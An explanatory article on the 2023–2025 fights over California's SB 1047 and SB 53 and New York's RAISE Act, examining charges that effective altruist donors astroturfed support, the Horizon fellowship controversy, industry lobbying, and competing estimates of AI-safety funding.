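# Astroturfing and "doomer cult" charges in the fights over US AI safety bills, 2023–2025

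## What were the bills, and what did the charge of astroturfing say?

In 2024 and 2025 the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on the safety of the most advanced AI models: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. The bills aimed at rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Opponents criticised the bills' wording and cost, and many also charged that a small network of groups, funded by a few donors in the effective altruism movement, had manufactured the appearance of public support. This practice is usually called astroturfing, after a brand of artificial grass. Venture capitalists, AI companies and federal officials made the charge, as did accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible with little or no regulation. It began with lobbying in Washington in 2023 and was repeated in the debates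 over the state bills, often with the insult "doomers" and sometimes "doomer cult".

### The three bills

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. All three bills identify such models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act also set a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. SB 53 has no minimum cost, but it reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The treatment of small firms that adapt other companies' models was contentious in the debate over SB 1047. Under AGORA's archived copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), such a firm would have taken on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the adaptation.

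The bills differ on whether a company may release a dangerous model. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acts with little supervision in ways that would be criminal in a person. The RAISE Act, as published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contained a similar ban, with a threshold of 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 has no such ban. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called it a "very light-touch approach" in which large developers must publish how they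 assess and manage catastrophic risks and follow what they publish, but the state sets no standard for the content. New York dropped its own ban in 2026, when it replaced the first RAISE Act with the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as first passed (New York, 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (New York, 2026) |
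|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $100 million in computing costs for frontier models | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Write a safety protocol; be able to shut the model down; hire an outside auditor yearly; release nothing that poses unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety protocol; release nothing that poses unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; file a disclosure statement with a new state office |
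| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for a repeat | $1 million, $3 million for a repeat |
| Outcome | Governor vetoed it, 29 September 2024 | Governor signed it, 29 September 2025 | Governor signed it, 19 December 2025, pending amendment | Governor signed it, 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
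| Text or analysis | AGORA | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | New York State Senate | New York State Senate |

SB 1047 began as a stricter bill. The March 2024 version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), required developers to decide before training whether they could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, and to certify their answer to a new Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. The later text has neither the perjury clause nor the division, so objections to the March version may not apply to the one that reached the governor. In its own analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained of "misconception" about the bill and called its requirements "not onerous". The committee was already working with the bill's author on amendments, and the industry associations that opposed the bill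 disagreed with its judgment. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used.

Newsom then convened a working group of academics, which reported in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who had carried SB 1047, based SB 53 on the group's recommendations. He made substantial concessions. According to the Assembly committee, the bill lost its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, its revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The Office of the Governor of California presented the law as a model for the nation in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

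The RAISE Act took a similar path after the New York legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators negotiated to restore some stricter terms. She signed the original bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), singled out the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law.

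### The attempts to preempt state laws

Congress and the White House meanwhile tried to stop the states from legislating. Under preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as the law firm DWT reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also directed the Commerce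 Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the question went back to Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would impose a three-year freeze on state laws governing how developers build models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would also make large developers hire independent auditors every six months, which is more than SB 53 requires.

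### Authors, sponsors and donors

Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "sponsor". In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill or formally backs it. Sponsors commonly help with drafting, recruit supporters and testify at hearings. Business groups, unions and charities all routinely sponsor bills there, and legislative staff name the sponsors in their analyses. In New York, a bill's sponsors are legislators. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, for example, describes the RAISE Act as sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores.

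*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists the three groups that sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. Encode Justice, later called Encode, is an advocacy group founded by young people. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy in general. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund, and the other two groups remained sponsors.

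Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members try to do the most good with each dollar or hour. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and people who compared charities by their results, and much of its money has gone to global health and farm animal welfare. Some members give priority to preventing human extinction, including from AI. They argue that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, so even a small reduction in its probability would do a great deal of good. People who reject that argument can still favour rules for frontier models to prevent lesser disasters, such as a cyberattack on a power grid.

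The largest donor to AI safety work in this tradition is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, is another major donor. Sam Bankman-Fried also gave heavily until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Critics who speak of "EA money" usually mean these few people and the foundations and funds they give through. The term is less accurate for groups that combine some of this money with other income, or that work on AI for their own reasons.

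### What counts as astroturfing

Franziska Keller, David Schoch and colleagues (2020), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, define political astroturfing as a centrally coordinated disinformation campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. They studied South Korea's 2012 presidential election, in which officers of the national intelligence service ran Twitter accounts while posing as private citizens. The definition excludes real citizens who happen to agree, because nobody coordinates them, and a trade association that lobbies under its own name, because it doesn't hide who it is.

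For a fight over legislation, it is more useful to define astroturfing slightly more widely, as presenting a campaign as the spontaneous work of ordinary citizens while hiding who organises or pays for it. This covers both invented citizens and real ones whose organiser stays hidden. *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), by the sociologist Edward Walker, studies a trade closely related to the second practice, in which companies pay consultants to recruit members of the public into campaigns. Payment alone does not meet the definition, because almost every lasting campaign pays somebody.

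Two other practices can be mistaken for astroturfing. In open advocacy, a foundation gives a group money through a publicly recorded grant, and the group argues its case under its own name. Some may think the foundation has too much power, but nobody has lied about who is speaking. The other practice is lobbying through prominent people, which political consultants call "grasstops" work. Its organisers look for a few individuals whom legislators will listen to, and don't claim to have broad public support. Wiener's office, for example, pointed to the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers in the world, because of their standing as scientists. Either practice can turn into astroturfing, for instance if a funded group passes itself off as a volunteer uprising or an expert conceals a fee. Whether that happened has to be established separately for each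 group.

### Six claims inside one charge

Opponents used the charge much more broadly than this definition allows. It combines at least six claims, any one of which can be true while the others are false. Hidden funding and a false show of public support are close to astroturfing in the strict sense, but the other claims could be true of an honest campaign.

1. The money came from few donors. Tax returns and grant databases bear on this directly. The claim holds for a group if one or two donors supplied most of its budget in the years when it worked on the bill, and fails if it had large income from unconnected sources. It needs checking group by group, because a total for the whole field can conceal a sponsor that lived mostly on other money.

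2. The source of the money was hidden. Evidence for this would be a donor who gave through an intermediary that does not name its contributors, or a group that denied or evaded the connection when someone asked. A 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby, need not name its donors, so the legal form itself leaves room for concealment. A grant that the funder had posted on its website before the hearings would count against the claim. Timing matters, since a tax return that appears a year after the vote is of little help to a legislator who has to cast one.

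3. The groups acted in concert. Joint letters and shared talking points are what any coalition produces, and they prove little. Stronger evidence would be a funder that set the positions of its grantees, or groups under common control that posed as strangers to one another. Grantees that took opposite sides on a bill, or refused to back one that their funder favoured, would weaken the claim.

4. The groups wrote the bills. Early drafts, emails and the recollections of legislative staff can settle who put the first words on paper. Since California expects sponsors to help with drafting, the more telling question is who controlled the text afterwards. The claim would fail in its strong form if authors accepted amendments that the sponsors opposed. In New York, Hochul's rewrite shows that whoever drafted the RAISE Act did not have the last word on it.

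5. There was little support beyond the funded groups. To test this one can take the list of a bill's supporters, strike out everyone who received money from the donors in question, and see who is left. Unions, companies and scientists without such funding would count against the claim. So would opinion polls, provided that the questions were neutral, which is far from certain when a supporter commissioned them. Votes in the legislature are weaker evidence: the California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, but legislators can agree on a bill that most voters have never heard of.

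6. The members believed through group pressure, or spoke from self-interest. These are two accusations, and they pull against each other, because the member of a cult is sincere and the profiteer is not. Group pressure would show in members who lost jobs or friends for doubting the danger, and the accusation weakens if people with no tie to the movement reached the same view independently. Self-interest calls for a financial stake, such as shares in a company that would sell the audits a bill requires. It also takes in regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve a firm or industry it is meant to restrain, as when a large AI company backs rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Someone who gave up such a stake, or who had never held one, would be hard to fit into that story.

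## How did the charge take shape in Washington in 2023?

Most of the charge's later content came from two publications in 2023. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that described people worried about AI as a mixture of zealots and profiteers, but he said little about who paid whom. In October the news outlet Politico traced money from Open Philanthropy to staff who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Politico's sources drew a conclusion from these payments that Andreessen was unlikely to share.

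### Andreessen's essay

Andreessen is a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a firm that invests in AI start-ups. He published "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate to regulate his industry. Altman testified that AI companies should meet safety requirements, possibly under a government licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023). A week before the essay, the Center for AI Safety released a statement, signed by the heads of leading AI companies, that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen later said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

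He based part of the essay on an idea from the American economist Bruce Yandle, who used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain why some regulations last. Yandle's example was the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers also supported them, because they profited from selling illegal drink while the legal shops were shut. The two groups did not need to meet or plan anything together.

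Andreessen (2023) applied the scheme to AI. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI would bring disaster without new restrictions. His bootleggers were chief executives who would earn more if regulation sheltered a few approved companies from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify. He thought the bootleggers usually get what they want because the Baptists are naive about politics, and he expected the same with AI.

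People could share Andreessen's suspicion of the companies without sharing his view of AI safety. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told the Los Angeles Times that Congress should ask what each company's proposals would mean for its profits. But Yandle's theory only explains who supports a rule. The rule may still be a good one, just as the Baptists could be right about drink even though the bootleggers supported the same rule.

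Andreessen also questioned the Baptists' sincerity. He wrote that professional AI safety researchers and ethicists are "paid to be doomers", a phrase that the newsletter Disconnect singled out in a scathing reply. He also called the belief in AI risk a cult. Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* quotes him as saying that the cult had drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors, "including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried", and that its members had "whipped themselves into a frenzy".

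A movement can contain both fanatics and opportunists, so the two accusations can both be true of different people. But Andreessen gave no way of telling them apart, and his evidence of opportunism was that people were paid for the work. By that standard, an engineer paid to inspect bridges would also be suspect. Andreessen had a financial interest too, since rules for AI developers could cost companies in his firm's portfolio money. Disconnect also recalled that a16z had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it turned to AI. An argument from motives settles little when both sides have something to gain, and none of this refutes what Andreessen wrote about AI itself.

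### Politico's investigation

On 13 October 2023 Brendan Bordelon, a technology lobbying reporter at Politico, published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money reached them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a young nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and places them in policy jobs.

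Several of these jobs were close to the centre of the debate. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarised the investigation for Fortune readers, reported that each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, a senator who had recently proposed licensing AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The practice was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which, as Lazzaro explained, lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government.

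Horizon grew out of a programme that Open Philanthropy had run under its own name. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, had helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that at CSET he met technical experts who wanted to work on policy but had no experience of it, and that he knew of few programmes that could train them. He had no nonprofit of his own, so Open Philanthropy agreed to host a trial programme.

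Open Philanthropy's grant record, dated January 2022, lists $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows, which is the "nearly $3 million" in Politico's report. The money covered biosecurity as well as AI, and some of it went to the fellows' host organisations and to running the programme, so the total is more than Open Philanthropy spent that year on AI fellows in Congress.

Horizon then became a separate organisation with launch grants from Open Philanthropy, and it spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. Its fellows train part time for about ten weeks and look for a host, where Horizon then pays them to work full time for one or two years. In 2023 most earned $105,000 a year plus a stipend for health insurance, while junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, earned $70,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people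 who would never take a government salary afterwards. He hoped that fellows would stay in public service, and many did. Critics could object that a temporary grant might in this way place someone in government for a whole career.

Bordelon also traced tens of millions of dollars in Open Philanthropy grants to think tanks that advise Washington on AI. The recipients included CSET, the Center for a New American Security and the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University Policy Fellowship 2022* also records $239,061 for a separate fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy.

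Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quoted him as saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", where they might write the laws that govern it. Open Philanthropy does not sell AI, so describing the fellows as the industry's staffers depends on its ties to companies that do. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, as VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* pointed out.

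Other critics in Bordelon's article thought the network had the wrong priorities. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the White House on AI, objected to a push to make long-term risk the only concern. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, said a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. They feared that Congress would focus on distant catastrophes and neglect harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and that the largest developers would benefit.

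This is close to Andreessen's account of the bootleggers, but he wanted Congress to leave AI largely to the market, while the critics in Bordelon's Politico series wanted it to regulate companies sooner and more firmly. Accelerationists could later cite the series for its map of donors and staff, though its critics did not share their aims.

### How Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that the foundation and Horizon were separate. He said Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing the fellows. His reply appears in The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile account in a conservative magazine. Levine also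 rejected Raji's argument about licensing. He told Politico that rules for frontier models would apply to companies with vast resources and would spare start-ups and independent researchers, whose systems he said were less dangerous.

Zwetsloot gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy a similar account of Horizon's independence, saying that it takes no policy positions and lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. Its fundraising policy rules out money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Asked about fellows from large AI companies, he said some former employees are quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there. He also mentioned other work, including that of a fellow who had helped run the federal programme for free Covid tests and masks.

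The evidence of secrecy is weak. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, but the foundation had advertised the fellowship publicly. Its call for applicants, published before the first placements in 2022, already listed congressional offices and executive agencies among the possible hosts. The grant record lists the fellows and the organisations that took them. A voter who dealt with a senator's AI adviser might still not have known who paid the adviser, despite the information on the foundation's website. But Horizon did not present its fellows as a spontaneous citizens' movement, so the programme does not fit the definition of astroturfing.

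A funder can influence policy without giving instructions if it pays to train and place people who already tend to share its concerns. Horizon says that it does not screen for ideology, but a programme with this origin would probably attract applicants from the effective altruism movement anyway. A senator who wanted help with AI and had little money to hire would then meet more of them than of their critics. Neither Lazzaro nor the Washington Examiner gives an example of Horizon or Open Philanthropy telling a fellow what to write, but this kind of influence would not involve such instructions.

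The Washington Examiner looked for signs of it in the fellows' work. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the Commerce Department. Export controls on advanced chips are popular among both effective altruists and national security conservatives, so the profiles do not show where the idea came from. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

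By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken some. That spread makes it hard to call the programme partisan, but it is weaker evidence about views on AI risk, on which members of either party may agree.

Horizon's later income is harder to trace than its first grant. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a tally of US tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 per cent. In 2024 another $10.9 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which individuals deposit money and recommend grants, and the public filings do not link a grant to the individual who recommended it. Zwetsloot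 said in 2023 that Horizon needed a wide range of funders. The filings do not show whether he found them or whether a few people gave by several routes.

The programme continued after the criticism. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reported in its recommendation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that the programme had placed more than 50 fellows and that all who had finished were still in policy or public service. It argued that the government badly needed them because fewer than 1 per cent of people who earn doctorates in AI go to work there. An announcement circulated at Rutgers in 2026 offered new fellows between $78,000 and more than $190,000 and listed the White House among the possible placements.

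### The "culture clash" and its unnamed sources

Bordelon published more articles on the network that December. One examined RAND, whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, he described as a well-known effective altruist. Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny had told colleagues that RAND's analyses "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action. This is better evidence of influence than the presence of a fellow in an office. The order also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that the later state bills use, though this does not prove that the same people wrote the order and the bills.

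On 30 December, Bordelon's *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington* described a culture clash between the movement's newcomers and the capital's established policy researchers. Observers used the word "cult". Unnamed researchers complained that members of the movement repeated their warnings so often, and in so many places, that they were skewing the debate. Six months after Andreessen used the insult, it had appeared in reporting on people with no obvious stake in AI start-ups.

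A reporter who knows the unnamed sources can vouch that they work in the field and made the complaint. The sources may have had good reason to stay anonymous, since Open Philanthropy funded many of the institutions where they might want to work. But readers cannot tell how many people shared their opinion, or whether they were competing with the movement for jobs and attention. A feeling that one view has become too loud is also poor evidence that the view changed a law. Better evidence would be a draft bill that changed after an adviser arrived, or a legislator's explanation of a change of mind.

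The same caution applies to Horizon's defenders. The Washington Examiner relied on an unnamed person close to the institute for the claim that fellows disagree widely about effective altruism. It also mentioned essays in which fellows criticised apocalyptic arguments about AI, and readers can check the essays.

The dispute had spread beyond Politico by the new year. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, published totals for its funding of the whole field. In January 2024, VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* reported the views of policy specialists outside the movement. Critics still complained mainly that talk of extinction crowded out present problems such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity.

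### Fellows and lobbyists on the industry's side

Bordelon also investigated industry funding, and on 3 December 2023 he published *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants like Google and Microsoft*. Tech companies including Google and Microsoft had given money to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which placed AI fellows in Senate offices. The structure resembled Horizon's. In both, a donor with an interest in AI policy paid an intermediary, which paid a person who worked for a senator. If this creates a conflict of interest, it does so in both cases. Stretton's complaint about the AI industry's staffers applies better to the company money, because Google and Microsoft sell the products that Congress was thinking of regulating.

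Companies can also reach the same staff by funding trips. In 2026 the ITI Institute, a technology industry nonprofit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. The group included aides to the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force, according to Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026). A trip pays for far less of an aide's time than a year's salary does, but the hosts of this one chose whom the aides would meet.

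The industry's lobbying was also much larger than the fellowship programme. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's account, about 24 times the cost of Horizon's first group. That total covers all the companies' lobbying, including on taxes and antitrust, so the ratio exaggerates the difference on AI. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted only lobbyists who worked on AI, and found 3,410 in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before. It counted each lobbyist once per client, so the 2023 total represents 2,136 different people.

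These lobbyists were not united against regulation. Public Citizen noted that technology companies employed close to 700 of the 3,410, or about 20 per cent. The rest worked for banks, hospitals, telecommunications firms and others with their own concerns. A fellow inside a Senate office may also have more influence than a lobbyist who gets a half-hour meeting. But given these figures, it is hard to believe that a dozen or so fellows had "taken over" Washington, as Politico's headline put it.

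In May 2024 Politico reported that a new wave of industry lobbyists had gained the upper hand over those who warned of catastrophe. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the companies' campaign a success, citing the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. Spending on AI lobbying kept growing and reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Open Philanthropy's network had bought access to offices where legislators were discussing AI, but it had not obtained a statute. RAND had helped with an executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025.

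## How much money came from effective altruist donors, and what did it pay for?

The fellowships that Politico investigated cost a small fraction of what effective altruist donors were spending on AI. By the end of 2023, critics had begun to add up the rest. Their totals rose from $500 million to more than $1 billion, and then to $43 billion in 2026, mostly because critics changed what they counted. A few donors did supply most of the money for work on AI risk, but only a small share of it went to the groups that sponsored the state bills.

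### Weiss-Blatt's first total

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, wrote in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* on 22 December 2023 that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into an "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. She took her data from the organisations' own websites, the search portal OpenBook and a list of donations that Vipul Naik maintains. The Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, later cited her article in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*.

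She named four funders. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money. The others were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn does much of his giving; the Future Fund, which FTX financed; and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from many people. She left out grants for what she called near-term concerns, such as jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation. That is reasonable if the question is who paid to study and publicise the risk of extinction. But her total does not separate lobbying from research.

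The article also doesn't list the grants behind the total, which makes double counting hard to rule out. For example, if Open Philanthropy gives $1 million to a smaller fund, which passes it on to a university, and both funders publish the gift, adding the two records gives $2 million. One grant can also appear under two names in different records. As a commenter explained under *lukeprog's quick takes*, on the effective altruists' main online forum, Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, paid them.

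Half a billion dollars over ten years averages $50 million a year. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Weiss-Blatt quoted, said the money could have saved 100,000 people from malaria, which implies a cost of $5,000 a life. Effective altruists have to take that objection seriously, because their movement grew out of such comparisons. But it is an objection to the donors' priorities, and would apply equally if everyone had always known where the money came from. Weiss-Blatt's method is evidence against the claim that the donors hid their giving, because a hostile outsider could add up ten years of it from records that they and their sympathisers had put online.

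### From $500 million to $1.5 billion

The larger totals come from a post on X, which the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* preserves. In it Weiss-Blatt mentioned two summaries of public data, one of $500 million and one of $883 million. She did not explain in the post who had compiled the larger figure or how. Both, she wrote, omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that organised the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Adding it gives:

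- $500 million + $665 million = $1,165 million
- $883 million + $665 million = $1,548 million

She rounded these down to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and described the movement's spending as over $1 billion. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, used her research to allege a billion-dollar propaganda campaign, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

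The two sums in each addition measure different things. The $500 million consists mainly of grants that donors had made to people who would spend them. The $665 million was the value of a cryptocurrency gift to FLI from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Weiss-Blatt herself described it in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* as a 2021 crypto donation of more than half a billion dollars. FLI could sell the coins for whatever the market would pay, invest the proceeds and spend them over decades. Spending 5 per cent a year, a common rate for American foundations, $665 million would support about $33 million of work annually.

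A total that includes both the gift and FLI's later grants also counts some money twice. To be consistent, a critic who counts FLI's reserves would also have to count the fortune that Moskovitz and Tuna have yet to give away.

Reserves still matter in politics because a group with hundreds of millions of dollars in the bank can pay lobbyists for years without asking a donor's permission. Legislators may reasonably want to know that. It is clearest to state the reserves and the spending separately, with a date for each.

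Counting all of FLI's money as effective altruist money is also doubtful. Weiss-Blatt wrote in her Techdirt article that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90 per cent of FLI's funds. That can't be true of the institute's whole history, because if Buterin's $665 million were the remaining tenth, Musk would have had to give about $6 billion. The percentage presumably describes the years before Buterin's gift, when a few million dollars made someone the dominant donor. Musk and Buterin have both worried publicly about AI, but neither gives mainly through the movement's institutions.

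### Open Philanthropy's share

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff, puts Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk alone at $330 million from the programme's start in 2016 until 2023. That is two-thirds of Weiss-Blatt's $500 million, which fits her statement that most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, gives a figure of $336 million. It describes the money as support for research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, although Open Philanthropy's programme also covered policy.

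Campos belongs to the field he describes, as the founder of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on managing AI risks. He had some reason to present the field as important, and less reason to present it as narrow. Yet he and Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, call it an "elite-led project" and contrast it with mass movements such as environmentalism and animal welfare. Its founders treated AI risk as a technical problem, which left the public little to do. Its protests were very small, and most participants were experts. Campos and Schiff also consider the field's reliance on a few rich donors dangerous, and give Bankman-Fried's fall as their example.

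The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, and that advocates turned to social media videos only later.

This supports the claim that the money came from few people. It fits less well with a charge of astroturfing, because funding laboratories, universities and think tanks doesn't imitate a crowd of ordinary citizens. Weiss-Blatt herself called the movement "top down". The student and blogger Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that the field was more fragmented than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks made out. Weiss-Blatt's map contains hundreds of separate entities, and their shared language doesn't prove that anyone coordinates them.

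An estimate from one of the donors suggests that critics may have underestimated the total for recent years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, estimated that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI in a single year, roughly what Weiss-Blatt had first counted for a decade. The estimate covers all philanthropists and may define the field more broadly. But Coefficient Giving was arguing that the field had too little money, so it had no reason to exaggerate the amount.

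### How the total reached $43 billion

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a far larger figure in its 2026 report *The $43 Billion Machine*. The group said a small network of donors had already deployed $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. About 86 per cent of the $43.7 billion total had therefore been pledged but not yet given.

The group widened the list of donors to include Anthropic's co-founders, board members, investors and employees, as well as LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. It counted more than $611 million in political donations, 99.8 per cent of them to Democrats. Rich Democrats support candidates for many reasons, and a donation to a presidential campaign is weak evidence of the donor's view of a California AI bill.

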